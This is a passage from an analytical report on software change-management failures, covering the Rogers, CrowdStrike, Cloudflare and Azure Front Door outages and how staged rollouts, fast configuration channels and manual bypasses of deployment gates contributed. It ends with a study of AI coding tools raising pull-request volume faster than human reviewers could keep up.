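The new algorithm needs to pass this test, but the test is easy. Rogers wrote the algorithm after learning what had gone wrong, and almost any serious replacement would give a High rating to the change that had just caused a national outage. Xona was also cautious. It called the algorithm more comprehensive but also complex, and concluded that it "could only be judged when put to the test".

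A better test would apply the algorithm to several years of old changes and compare its ratings with the results. That would show how many harmful changes and how many harmless ones it rated High. The published report contains no such figures. Because of the redactions, readers also can't tell whether earlier successes still lower the rating.

According to public information, laboratory testing can now reduce a change's risk level. This is a better reason to lower a rating than the success of earlier phases, because staff test the change they are about to make. The value of a test depends on how closely the laboratory resembles the live network, and Xona could not assess whether Rogers's tests were comprehensive enough. A superficial test could do harm by lowering the rating and so removing stricter checks.

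Rogers also added overload protection to its distribution and core routers. This may be the most valuable fix, because it should contain a flood of routes even if the algorithm gives the wrong rating and reviewers miss the fault. Xona noted that the protection prevents a similar outage only while it stays in place.

Other measures should speed up recovery. Rogers built a separate network for managing its equipment, bought backup connections from other providers and gave competitors' SIM cards to more of its incident staff. It also began separating its mobile and wired core networks, at an estimated cost of 261 million Canadian dollars, so that a single fault would be less likely to take down both. Xona judged the measures satisfactory overall but considered careful adherence to the new procedures the most effective protection against a similar outage.

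After its mobile network failed for almost 22 hours in April 2021, Rogers improved its testing and its handling of changes. According to Xona, Rogers did not fully extend those improvements to the core network, where the 2022 outage began. Marshall's launch constraint had likewise covered only one of the two kinds of booster joint.

Outsiders can do little to check whether the latest repairs work. The CRTC had Xona's report by December 2023, but it published only a summary in July 2024 and a redacted full version that November, after two outside groups had asked for disclosure. In December 2025, CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to Howard Slawner* (2025) asked Rogers for another progress report and told it to make as much information public as possible. Rogers replied in July 2026 that the measures continued to address reliability problems effectively, according to CRTC's *General Information*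 page on the case. That is the company's own assessment, and four years without a repeat of the outage is again a short run of successes from which to judge the risk.

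## CrowdStrike, 2024, and Cloudflare, 2025: fast channels outside the staged rollout

Rogers's algorithm relaxed the checks on one change at a time. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, two American security companies, exempted whole classes of change from their staged rollouts. They had good reason, since attackers change their methods quickly and a late defence may be useless. Each company released new software in stages but sent the data and settings that control it through a fast channel. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update in CrowdStrike's fast channel crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Cloudflare's fast channel spread the faults behind two large outages in late 2025. At least two of these three changes had no obvious need for speed.

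### Two kinds of update at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It can monitor far more from there than an ordinary program can, but a serious error in the kernel stops the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. One, Sensor Content, includes code and comes with each new version of the sensor. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on it, then released it in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

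Rapid Response Content is data that specifies which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike sends it from the cloud, so the company can respond to a new kind of attack without releasing a new version of the sensor. A program called the Content Validator checked each update, but CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind on the sensor had no similar control over this content.

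CrowdStrike stresses that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and not code. That is accurate, but the sensor's kernel software has to read the data, so a bad file can crash a computer just as bad code can. Microsoft's certification programme for this type of software, an outside gate, also did not cover content files that CrowdStrike sent out after a sensor version was tested. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests for each version used the content files that existed at the time.

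### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of detection rule, for attacks that abuse the mechanisms Windows programs use to exchange messages. The file defining the rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The mismatch did no harm at first, because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The 12 fixed cases in CrowdStrike's automated tests all had a wildcard there too. On 5 March the new rule type passed the company's stress test on a range of Windows systems. CrowdStrike released the first rule that day and three more in April, without trouble.

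On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. When Windows next notified the sensor of a message between programs, the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed the computer.

The Content Validator passed the rule because it checked rules against the definition file, which wrongly specified 21 values. Loading the new rule on one real Windows computer with the current sensor would probably have exposed the problem, but running the validator more often or more carefully against the same definition would not. CrowdStrike had run a similar stress test on the rule type in March but did not require one for each later rule, so the new rules were exempt from both the stress test and the staged rollout.

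CrowdStrike gives the March test, trust in the validator, and the earlier successful deployments as its three reasons for releasing the July rules. The third relies on the same inference that Rogers had built into its algorithm, but CrowdStrike had even less evidence for it. By the same calculation, four successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 53%. They also provided no evidence about the 21st field, because none of the four rules had used it.

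The preliminary review describes the July release as part of "regular operations", intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The data may well have been valuable, but neither of CrowdStrike's accounts suggests that getting it an hour later would have endangered customers. The company had built the channel for rapid response and was also using it for routine work.

### The crash and the repairs

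CrowdStrike published the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the update, but it did not restart the ones that had crashed. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that banks, airlines and broadcasters were among the thousands of organisations affected, and that some took weeks to recover fully because people had to roll back or reset devices. According to CrowdStrike, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

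A canary would very likely have limited the damage, because the fault occurred under ordinary conditions and its symptom was hard to miss. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, which would still have been a serious incident.

The company made repairs at several points:

- **The mismatch itself.** CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply 21 values, and from 27 July its build tools checked that the numbers agree for every rule type.
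- **The sensor's handling of bad data.** From 25 July, new sensor code checked the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike planned to extend this to older versions by 9 August.
- **The validator.** It now allowed only wildcards in the 21st field for this rule type, with a more general check due by 19 August.
- **Testing.** CrowdStrike began testing every new rule, not just the first of each type, and added tests that put something other than a wildcard in each field.
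- **Release.** New rules go to a canary and then to successively larger groups, with a wait at each stage. Customers can choose when and where to receive them.

The first three repairs make this crash very unlikely to recur. The staged rollout probably matters more because it also protects against faults that nobody has thought of yet. The Stack, a technology news site, made a similar point when the preliminary review came out, noting that CrowdStrike had relied on a validator instead of a deployment process that tested how updates behaved on customers' machines.

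CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code, and began an independent review of its process from development to release.

### Delta's lawsuit and who paid for the crash

Delta Air Lines suffered more than most CrowdStrike customers. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million passengers, and puts the airline's losses at over $500 million.

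Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal section of its annual report filed in March 2026, Delta's allegations include gross negligence, breach of contract, a defective product, computer trespass, fraud by omission and unfair business practices. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims at CrowdStrike's request, and by March 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence on the rest. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. Both cases were pending in June 2026, so no court had yet decided whether releasing the update in this way was negligent.

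The dispute will probably be partly about how much of Delta's loss CrowdStrike caused. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights, and most other airlines recovered within a few days. That comparison helps CrowdStrike because the same update hit all of them, but it is irrelevant to whether the update should have gone out untested.

CrowdStrike has fared better in other cases. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by investors who said the company had misled them about its testing, and that judgment is now final. A federal court also dismissed a class action by airline passengers, one of whom asked the US Supreme Court in September 2026 to hear the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

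CrowdStrike has so far borne only a small share of the damage, according to its accounts. It recorded about $178 million in expenses from the incident over two financial years, after expected insurance payments. ITPro cites an estimate of $5.4 billion for the cost to affected companies, about 30 times as much. The $178 million leaves out the concessions CrowdStrike offered customers and any business it lost, and a large award to Delta would raise its share. Still, a supplier that bears a small share of the cost of a crash has too little reason to slow down its updates, which is an argument for letting customers decide when they receive them.

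### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. It carries roughly 20% of global web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026).

Cloudflare scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring software reads a file listing the traits to look for. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. In its postmortem of the November outage, Cloudflare (2025) defends the speed by saying that attackers change tactics quickly.

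At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that produced the file. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so traits to more than the 200 that the software carrying customers' traffic could hold. That software failed on machines that received the oversized file. Core traffic was mostly flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

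The engineers were changing the database one part at a time, but this did not contain the fault, because any part that had already changed could produce a bad file, which then went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Good and bad files alternated every few minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

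### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The second outage came 17 days later. Cloudflare (2025) describes the following sequence in its postmortem:

1. **An urgent security fix entered the staged rollout.** That week, researchers had disclosed a critical vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall could inspect up to 128 kilobytes of each request's content, and engineers began raising this to 1 megabyte so that it would protect as many React users as possible. They used the gradual deployment system.
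2. **A test tool could not cope.** During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they decided to turn it off.
3. **They turned it off through the fast channel.** Cloudflare has a kill switch for firewall rules that misbehave. It works through the global configuration system, which has no gradual rollout and reaches every server within seconds.
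4. **The kill switch exposed an old bug.** Engineers had never used it on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules. The firewall skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results of the rules it had not run. On servers with the older version of Cloudflare's software, the request failed.

The outage affected customers who were on that older version and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic Cloudflare served.

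The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began. If the change had gone to a few data centres first and waited there for five minutes, the same alerts could have led staff to stop it before it reached the rest of the network.

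Cloudflare's engineers deployed the urgent React fix through the slow channel but used the fast one for a housekeeping change to the tool. Cloudflare's later account of the outage presents the tool change as part of the race against attackers. This is loosely true, because engineers made the change while deploying the React fix. But by the original account, leaving the tool broken for an hour would not have harmed customers.

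Cloudflare had a written procedure for the kill switch. Staff had used it successfully in earlier incidents and followed it this time, so stricter discipline would not have helped.

The channel was also already under review because of the November outage. Cloudflare had told hundreds of customers about its plans to stop single updates from causing widespread damage. It believed those plans would have helped on 5 December, but the work was not finished. It would be unfair to expect a company to rebuild such a system in 17 days, but a temporary rule would have been much quicker. For example, Cloudflare could have limited the global channel to stopping attacks or outages already under way, which would have forbidden the 5 December change to turn off an unneeded tool. After the second outage, Cloudflare went further and stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and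 reverse them.

After the November outage, in which engineers struggled to turn off a broken feature, Cloudflare announced that it would enable more global kill switches, among other steps. This was sensible, but using a kill switch also changes the live network, and on 5 December one such change caused another outage.

### Exempting a class of change

In all three outages, the bug was in software the company had already released, and data or a setting sent through the fast channel exposed it.

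| Outage | Bug in released software | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | sensor supplied 20 values for 21 fields | a rule that used the 21st field |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | traffic software failed if the bot file listed over 200 traits | a file with duplicate entries |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | firewall looked for results of rules it had skipped | a kill switch used on a new type of rule |

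"It's only configuration" is a poor reason to exempt a change from staged rollout. Testing shows that the software works with the data it has processed so far. New data can send it down a path that no test or customer has ever used, so users can get new behaviour even when the code hasn't changed. Exemptions should depend on how much damage a change could do and how quickly someone could undo it, which have little to do with whether the change is code or data.

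Exempting a whole class of changes from staged rollout also tends to let through more changes than the exemption's original purpose would justify, because nobody has to claim that a particular change is urgent. At CrowdStrike, a rule to collect data went out the same way as a rule to block an attack in progress. The fast channel may also be the only tool available. Cloudflare's global system could not do gradual rollouts, so an engineer who wanted to turn off the test tool slowly would have had to find another way.

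These exceptions are hard to notice in a company's records of waivers or emergency bypasses, because each change followed the normal process for its type. They are easier to see with the formula for how much a gate stops, which includes coverage. CrowdStrike's staged rollout had zero coverage of content updates, so it stopped no faulty ones, however good it was at catching faults in the sensor.

### Code Orange

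On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare published a repair plan that took priority over all its other work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software had to pass several gates before it could serve traffic worldwide, starting with employees' traffic, then free customers', then everyone else's, but configuration skipped all of these gates. The company had treated the speed of its global configuration channel as a feature, but now concluded that near-instant deployment, though useful in many cases, was "rarely necessary". It promised to put configuration through the same process as software by the end of March 2026.

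Cloudflare announced in spring 2026 that it had finished the repair. Its main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with health checks and automatic reversal. It can handle both a data file like the one in November and a control setting like the one in December. Before Snapstone, teams needed considerable effort to stage configuration changes, and they did not do so consistently. Making staging easier may be the most important part of the repair, because people are much more likely to use a safe route when it is easy.

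Cloudflare also changed its systems so that, when a bad file gets through, they keep using the last good version where possible. If there is none, the response depends on the product. The bot software, for example, would let traffic pass without the latest scores. This protection makes updates safer without delaying them.

The third set of repairs concerned emergency access. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so during the outages some staff could not reach the systems they needed to fix. Only a handful of people could use the existing break-glass path, and it gave access to few tools. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 key services and, on 7 April 2026, held a drill with more than 200 staff. Rogers had found out during its outage how badly it needed such a path. A drill lets a company find the gaps with far less disruption.

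The staged process may still have gaps. In December, Cloudflare planned controlled rollouts for any configuration change, but its spring announcement opens with the claim that internal changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". Cloudflare then says that products handling customers' traffic now use the staged process for all configuration, but it also describes teams bringing a dangerous type of configuration into Snapstone once a review or an incident has identified it. If coverage depends on people recognising the danger first, some dangerous types will be missed, as the December bug was for years.

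Cloudflare also turned its lessons into mandatory engineering rules, which AI reviewers apply to all its code. It claims these rules would have blocked the code behind both outages. That is plausible, since both bugs were simple failures to handle unexpected input, but as with Rogers's new algorithm, it is easy to write a rule that catches a known fault.

### Outages during and after the repairs

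The repair work caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff removed these addresses by hand when customers asked, which Cloudflare considered risky, so engineers wrote a task to automate the removal as part of Code Orange.

Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was supposed to fetch only the addresses waiting for deletion. It left the relevant setting blank, so the system returned every address. The task then began deleting them, and each deletion took effect on the live network immediately. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, about 1,100 blocks of addresses had gone offline, a quarter of the blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare. Full recovery took just over six hours from the start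 of the incident.

Cloudflare's tests had covered a customer removing addresses, but not the automated task removing them by itself. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, points out that the engineers were trying to make changes safer by automating a dangerous manual job, and that a bug in the automation caused the outage. The staged process for this kind of data was still under construction, and finishing it before automating the deletions would have been safer. The task deleted addresses one after another, which gave an engineer time to save the other three quarters.

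Later incidents provide little evidence of whether the finished repairs work. Tech Times reports two in early June 2026: a hardware fault that disrupted traffic through Dallas for about 20 minutes, and a certificate problem on some websites that recurred within a week. Neither appears to have involved a setting sent to the whole network at once. Exame's *O que é a Cloudflare* (2026) reports connection errors with worldwide effects on 12 June, but gives no cause.

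On 3 September users again reported problems with Cloudflare. According to IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down* (2026), the company said it had no significant disruption, while one independent tracker had counted 76 outages across 49 parts of its service in the previous 30 days. Such counts are a poor guide to the risk of a global failure because they can include very small faults.

It would be more useful to know how many faulty configuration changes Snapstone has stopped and how much traffic each affected before it was stopped, but Cloudflare does not give these figures in its announcement. It does report that one system went through more than 50 staged deployments in a week, which at least suggests that staging has not made releases rare.

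### Is the speed worth it?

The argument for fast channels, as for emergency bypasses, is that customers are exposed to attack while they wait. CrowdStrike (2024) argues that regular content updates let security products adapt quickly to new threats, and Cloudflare said much the same about its bot file. The argument is clearly right for some changes, such as a rule that blocks an attack already spreading from company to company.

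But a short delay would have caught these faults, though a subtle performance problem might need days. Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes of the December change, and CrowdStrike's update crashed computers as soon as a common type of event occurred.

A rough calculation shows when a staged rollout is worth the delay. Suppose that one content update in 1,000 would cause a crash as expensive as CrowdStrike's if it went to everyone at once, and that a one-hour staged rollout would prevent nearly all of the damage. Using the $5.4 billion estimate, staging saves about $5.4 million per update, so it is worthwhile unless an hour's delay costs customers more than that on average. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the saving falls to $54,000, and the delay could cost a company's thousands of customers about as much. Both rates are invented, and CrowdStrike has not published enough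 to estimate the real one.

The benefit of speed also varies widely around the average. Most of it probably comes from a few updates that block attacks already under way, while a rule that only gathers data protects nobody in its first hour. It would therefore make sense to sort changes by the harm of waiting instead of by type. Cloudflare already did this once, when it released the React fix through its gradual system even though attackers wanted to exploit the critical vulnerability.

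The evidence is biased towards staging, however, because outages are easy to see and attacks prevented by a fast update are hard to count. Companies that have just apologised for an outage also have a strong incentive to promise more gates. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both chose staged rollouts after their outages, but this is only moderate evidence that staging is right for most updates. The better evidence is that the necessary delay was short.

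A fast channel is also much easier to defend when the damage from a bad change can be undone quickly. When Cloudflare reversed its December change, traffic returned within a minute. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file but could not revive the crashed computers remotely, and in that situation a few minutes of exposure can mean weeks of work for customers.

Fast channels are a good way to reverse a bad change, since delay prolongs the outage and the earlier version has usually run safely before. They are also a good way to stop an attack in progress. For a security company, a narrow exception for such cases seems reasonable if someone has to state the harm of waiting and the system records the answer, though Microsoft has adopted a stricter rule against any bypass. Engineers should also try each kill switch in a test environment, on every type of rule it might have to stop, before an emergency.

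## Azure Front Door, 2025: a block overridden by hand, then a check that saw nothing

The changes behind the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages skipped staged rollout. Microsoft did stage this kind of change on Azure Front Door, but the service still had two large outages in October 2025. On 9 October, engineers overrode by hand a gate that had blocked bad data. On 29 October, a faulty configuration passed the gate without anyone bypassing it, because the crash came after the checks had finished.

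### Five to ten minutes to reach the world

Azure Front Door, like Cloudflare's network, sits between websites and their visitors. It has more than 210 sites around the world and hundreds of thousands of customers, who set their own rules for where traffic goes and which requests to block. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that software called the control plane accepts a customer's change and translates it into metadata, which here means instructions for the servers that carry the traffic. Those servers, called the data plane, then load the metadata.

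ConfigShield, a protection system, releases each change first to a pre-canary group, then to a canary, then to larger and larger groups. The change advances only if errors and delays stay within strict limits, and each check also covers the earlier stages again. After a successful rollout, the system saves the configuration as the "last known good" version, which it can restore if a later change fails.

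Microsoft took two to three weeks to roll out new software, and updates to shared security data waited more than 12 hours. Customers' own changes, the source of both outages, went everywhere in 5 to 10 minutes because customers of networks like Front Door expect that speed.

### 9 October: the cleanup

On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a defect in a new version of the control plane, which produced metadata that the servers could not handle. The protection system blocked the metadata. Microsoft then stopped sending requests to the new version, according to its preliminary review, reprinted by Boltrics, a software company that relies on Azure. No customer had noticed anything at that point.

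The bad metadata was still stuck in the system two days later, when engineers began removing it by hand. Their cleanup bypassed the protection system and let the metadata spread past the canary sites to the next stage, where it triggered an old bug and crashed servers. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the cleanup began at 07:30 UTC and first affected customers at 07:50. The damage grew until 09:15. Availability recovered by 12:50, though some customers had slow connections until 16:00.

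At the peak, about 6% of requests failed in Europe and 16% in Africa. A larger share of the network was down, but traffic moved to the sites that still worked. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the crashes affected 26% of the service's infrastructure in the affected regions, while a later Microsoft summary gives the same percentage for its sites worldwide.

Undoing part of the emergency response, itself a change to a live system, led to a second outage that day. Engineers had routed traffic for Microsoft's management portals around Front Door so that customers could reach the portals. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a separate review of the portal problems, engineers began moving the traffic back at 19:39, and the portals started failing four minutes later.

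### Why a cleanup did not look like a deployment

Engineers probably think of a deployment as adding something, such as a feature or a new rule. The cleanup instead removed data everyone knew was bad, so it could easily seem to make the system safer. The danger also appeared to be over, because the gate had contained the metadata and the faulty control plane was out of use.

A better test is whether the work can change what live servers load. This cleanup could, so it needed the same stages as any other change. Rogers's engineers were also cleaning up when they deleted the filter, and Cloudflare's automated task withdrew customers' addresses as part of a cleanup. The work on 9 October had little apparent urgency, so the only drawback of staging it would probably have been some delay.

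Maintenance is an easy bypass to miss because it may leave no waiver or emergency ticket behind. Staff see it as housekeeping, and some of it runs without anyone starting it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two later cases in other Azure services:

- In December 2025 an internal system automatically replaced a secret key that the team had meant to replace by hand. This disrupted the management of Azure services in China and, later the same day, in the separate cloud for the US government. The timers had been running since February.
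- In February 2026 an automated job to remove anonymous access from Microsoft's storage accounts also removed it from accounts that needed it. The job started region by region, but a defect in its health assessment let it spread quickly, and customers in many regions had trouble creating or scaling virtual machines. Microsoft promised to bring the job closer to its normal deployment practices.

### 29 October: a crash five minutes late

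Microsoft's *Azure Incident Retrospective* (2025), a public webcast about the first outage, was due on 30 October. The second outage began the day before. Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025) reprints Microsoft's final review, which gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Valid customer changes, made across two control plane versions, produce faulty metadata |
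| 15:36 | The metadata reaches a pre-production stage, and the health checks pass |
| 15:39 | Most sites have the metadata |
| 15:41 | Pre-production servers start to crash |
| 15:43 | The protection system stops all configuration changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have reached sites worldwide |

The servers loaded the new configuration without trouble and reported that they were healthy. A background process later cleared the old data, and a bug in how it tracked which data was still in use crashed the servers. The crash came about five minutes after loading, but the protection system waited only about one minute between stages, so most of the network already had the same fault when the first servers failed.

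The saved backup did not help. The system relied on the same health checks to judge the rollout and to choose the backup, so when the checks missed the fault, it stored the faulty configuration as the last known good version. Having many separate sites did not help either. ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, points out that servers in ten countries can still fail together if they all receive instructions from the same source.

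Engineers removed the problematic configurations from the latest snapshot by hand and started sending it out at 17:40. Microsoft cited stability as its reason for not restoring an older snapshot. The edited snapshot was available to all sites by 17:50, but the outage lasted until 00:05. A defect in the recovery process had invalidated each server's local store of translated configurations, so servers had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of these configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

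The outage affected every application on Front Door and many of Microsoft's own services. Alaska Airlines and the supermarket chain Kroger reported problems, and the Scottish Parliament reportedly suspended voting.

### Stopping power and detection

The system had flagged the bad metadata two days before the 9 October failure, but the change went ahead anyway. If the cleanup counts as a separate change, the problem was instead that it never went through the gate. Either way, a more sensitive health check would not have helped.

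On 29 October, every change went through the checks, but they detected nothing until it was too late. The system could not halt changes until it detected a problem. Once it detected the crashes, it halted all changes within about two minutes, so that part of the gate worked well. According to CRN, Microsoft responded to the first outage by hardening its procedures so that no operation would bypass the protection system. That was a reasonable repair, but it could not have prevented the 29 October outage, because nothing was bypassed.

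Microsoft's early accounts blurred this distinction. Its preliminary review of 9 October did not mention the bypass, and the listed repairs dealt only with the two bugs and slow recovery. Its preliminary review of 29 October, quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, attributed the outage to "a software defect that allowed deployments to bypass safety validations". According to the final review, the configuration had passed those validations. The first outage called for stricter enforcement and the second for a better check, but someone who read only the early accounts would have concluded the opposite.

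Both weaknesses appeared in another part of Azure on 30 September 2026. According to a later entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history*, a temporary restriction had paused system updates for many network gateways. When it expired, a large number of updates resumed within a short time instead of in stages. Some gateways also reported being healthy before they had restored their settings, so the update moved on to their backups and customers lost both. Microsoft expected to make paused updates resume in stages by October 2026 and to finish better health checks by March 2027. It evidently had not extended its Front Door repairs to every service with a similar problem.

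### The repairs

Microsoft extended the protection system to all work on Front Door's configuration, including internal cleanup and maintenance. Tiwari and colleagues describe changes to both procedures and tools. The changes to tools matter more, because the engineers on 9 October could have followed a rule about deployments only if they had recognised their cleanup as one.

To fix the second fault, Microsoft made configuration processing synchronous, so a server finishes all the work before the change can advance. Microsoft says it can now detect any problem from incompatible metadata within 10 seconds at each stage. It also added stages and lengthened the waits between them.

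Another repair is a process that Microsoft calls the Food Taster, an isolated copy of the configuration-loading software that runs on each server and carries no customer traffic. It tries each new configuration first, and the rest of the server loads that configuration only if the Food Taster succeeds. If the Food Taster crashes, customers should notice nothing. In the second post of the series, also titled *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a January 2026 drill in which engineers injected faulty configurations. The Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system halted the update within about five seconds.

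The drill shows that the mechanism works for a fault that crashes the Food Taster promptly. A fault that only certain requests trigger could still get through, because the Food Taster receives no requests.

Microsoft therefore also limited the damage from a bad configuration that passes every check. A crash in a server's controlling process used to take down the processes that carried traffic, but those processes now keep running on the last good configuration. Microsoft also moved some of its own critical services to a setup that uses a day-old configuration. A fault would have to go undetected for a day to reach this setup, so it is a more independent backup than a snapshot saved minutes after the rollout.

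### The cost of waiting 45 minutes

The extra stages and waits raised the time for a customer's change to take effect everywhere from 5–10 minutes to about 45. The delay applied to every type of operation, including new firewall rules and cache purges, which delete stored copies of a page so that visitors get the current one. A customer under attack could wait 45 minutes for a new rule to reach every location, and a correction to a mistaken change presumably took just as long.

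Before that, customers could make no changes for about a week. Microsoft froze changes after the outage, began working through the queue on 2 November and lifted the freeze on 5 November.

In February 2026 a customer on Microsoft's support forum asked whether to switch to Amazon's competing service because purges were so slow. Venkatesan S (2026), a moderator, replied that purges were taking 20 to 45 minutes and that there was no official date for a return to the old speed. The moderator also mentioned errors when customers deployed new versions of their sites. One complaint is little evidence of how many customers would leave, but it shows that the problem was more than an inconvenience.

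Microsoft had promised to cut the time to about 15 minutes by January 2026. In March, about six weeks after that deadline, it reported a time of about 20 minutes, which recovered roughly two thirds of the lost speed, and expected to reach 15 by the end of April. It is unclear whether it met the April target, and even 15 minutes would be slower than before the outages.

A much smaller delay would have been enough. If the first stage had lasted six minutes instead of one, the crash would have appeared there, and a rollout would have taken 10 to 15 minutes. But nobody knew in advance that the fault would take five minutes to appear, and other faults take far longer. In December 2025, Microsoft rolled out a database change to a service that manages access rights, and every health signal stayed normal. The change reached the servers with the heaviest workload on a Friday evening, and customers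 began having trouble on Monday morning, about 58 hours later.

No practical wait for customers' changes would catch a fault like that. Synchronous processing is a better repair for the bug of 29 October because it removes the delay instead of relying on a longer wait. Longer waits are still useful against unknown faults, but each extra minute probably catches fewer of them and inconveniences customers about as much. Microsoft was therefore sensible to slow everything down at first and shorten the waits once the other protections were in place.

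### Should anyone be able to bypass the gate?

The best argument for banning every bypass is that people who use one usually think it is safe, as the engineers on 9 October presumably did. A rule that allowed bypasses for safe maintenance would have let their cleanup through. Tools that always enforce the stages do not depend on anyone's judgement of the risk.

The main objection is that the gate itself can fail, and might then reject every change, including the one that would repair it. An outage can also make a working gate useless. Front Door's checks require errors and delays to stay within fixed limits, but when most servers are already crashing, even a good repair would start outside those limits. A check that compares the updated servers with the others to see whether they do better, as in Google's canary comparisons, would work better in that situation.

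Delay is a fairly weak objection to a slower rollout of the fix. Sending the corrected configuration through a 45-minute rollout on 29 October would have added about 35 minutes to an outage of more than eight hours. That is a substantial delay, but a second faulty configuration could have done much more harm, especially since engineers had edited this one by hand.

Microsoft kept some special routes for recovery. Operators can restore any earlier saved version with one click. With authorisation, they can also order a server to discard its stored configurations and rebuild them, which Tiwari and colleagues call an "operational escape hatch". Neither requires engineers to write new configuration in a hurry, so both are safer than a general permission to skip the checks. Cloudflare's wider emergency access is also compatible with a strict gate, because Cloudflare can let staff into a broken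 system without letting them skip the rollout.

A ban on bypasses is a good rule for maintenance, where waiting usually does little harm. For emergencies, engineers need to build and rehearse a recovery route beforehand, or they will have to improvise one during the outage. The ban also makes the quality of the checks more important, since staff who know that nothing can get around the gate may place too much trust in whatever passes it.

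## Human review when AI multiplies the number of changes

Azure's staged rollout runs on software, so it can check as many changes as customers make, but code review depends on people's time. AI coding tools help engineers write changes much faster, while their colleagues have the same number of hours to read them. Reviewers may respond by skipping some changes, which lowers coverage, or by hurrying through all of them, which lowers detection.

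### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting it. The company did not limit engineers' use of AI tools. The study used the tools' usage logs and the history of 196,212 pull requests.

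The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after first using an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. The researchers' method, staggered difference-in-differences, measures the effect of AI if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

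Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not explain all of this increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46, but two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero. Reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whatever the cause. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

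Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold, because both the total and their share of it tripled. The number that drew a written comment rose by about two thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but not nearly enough to keep up.

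The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since most changes are fine and need no comment. But if reviewers had kept reading with the same care, more changes should have led to more comments, unless AI reviewers had already pointed out the problems that people used to mention.

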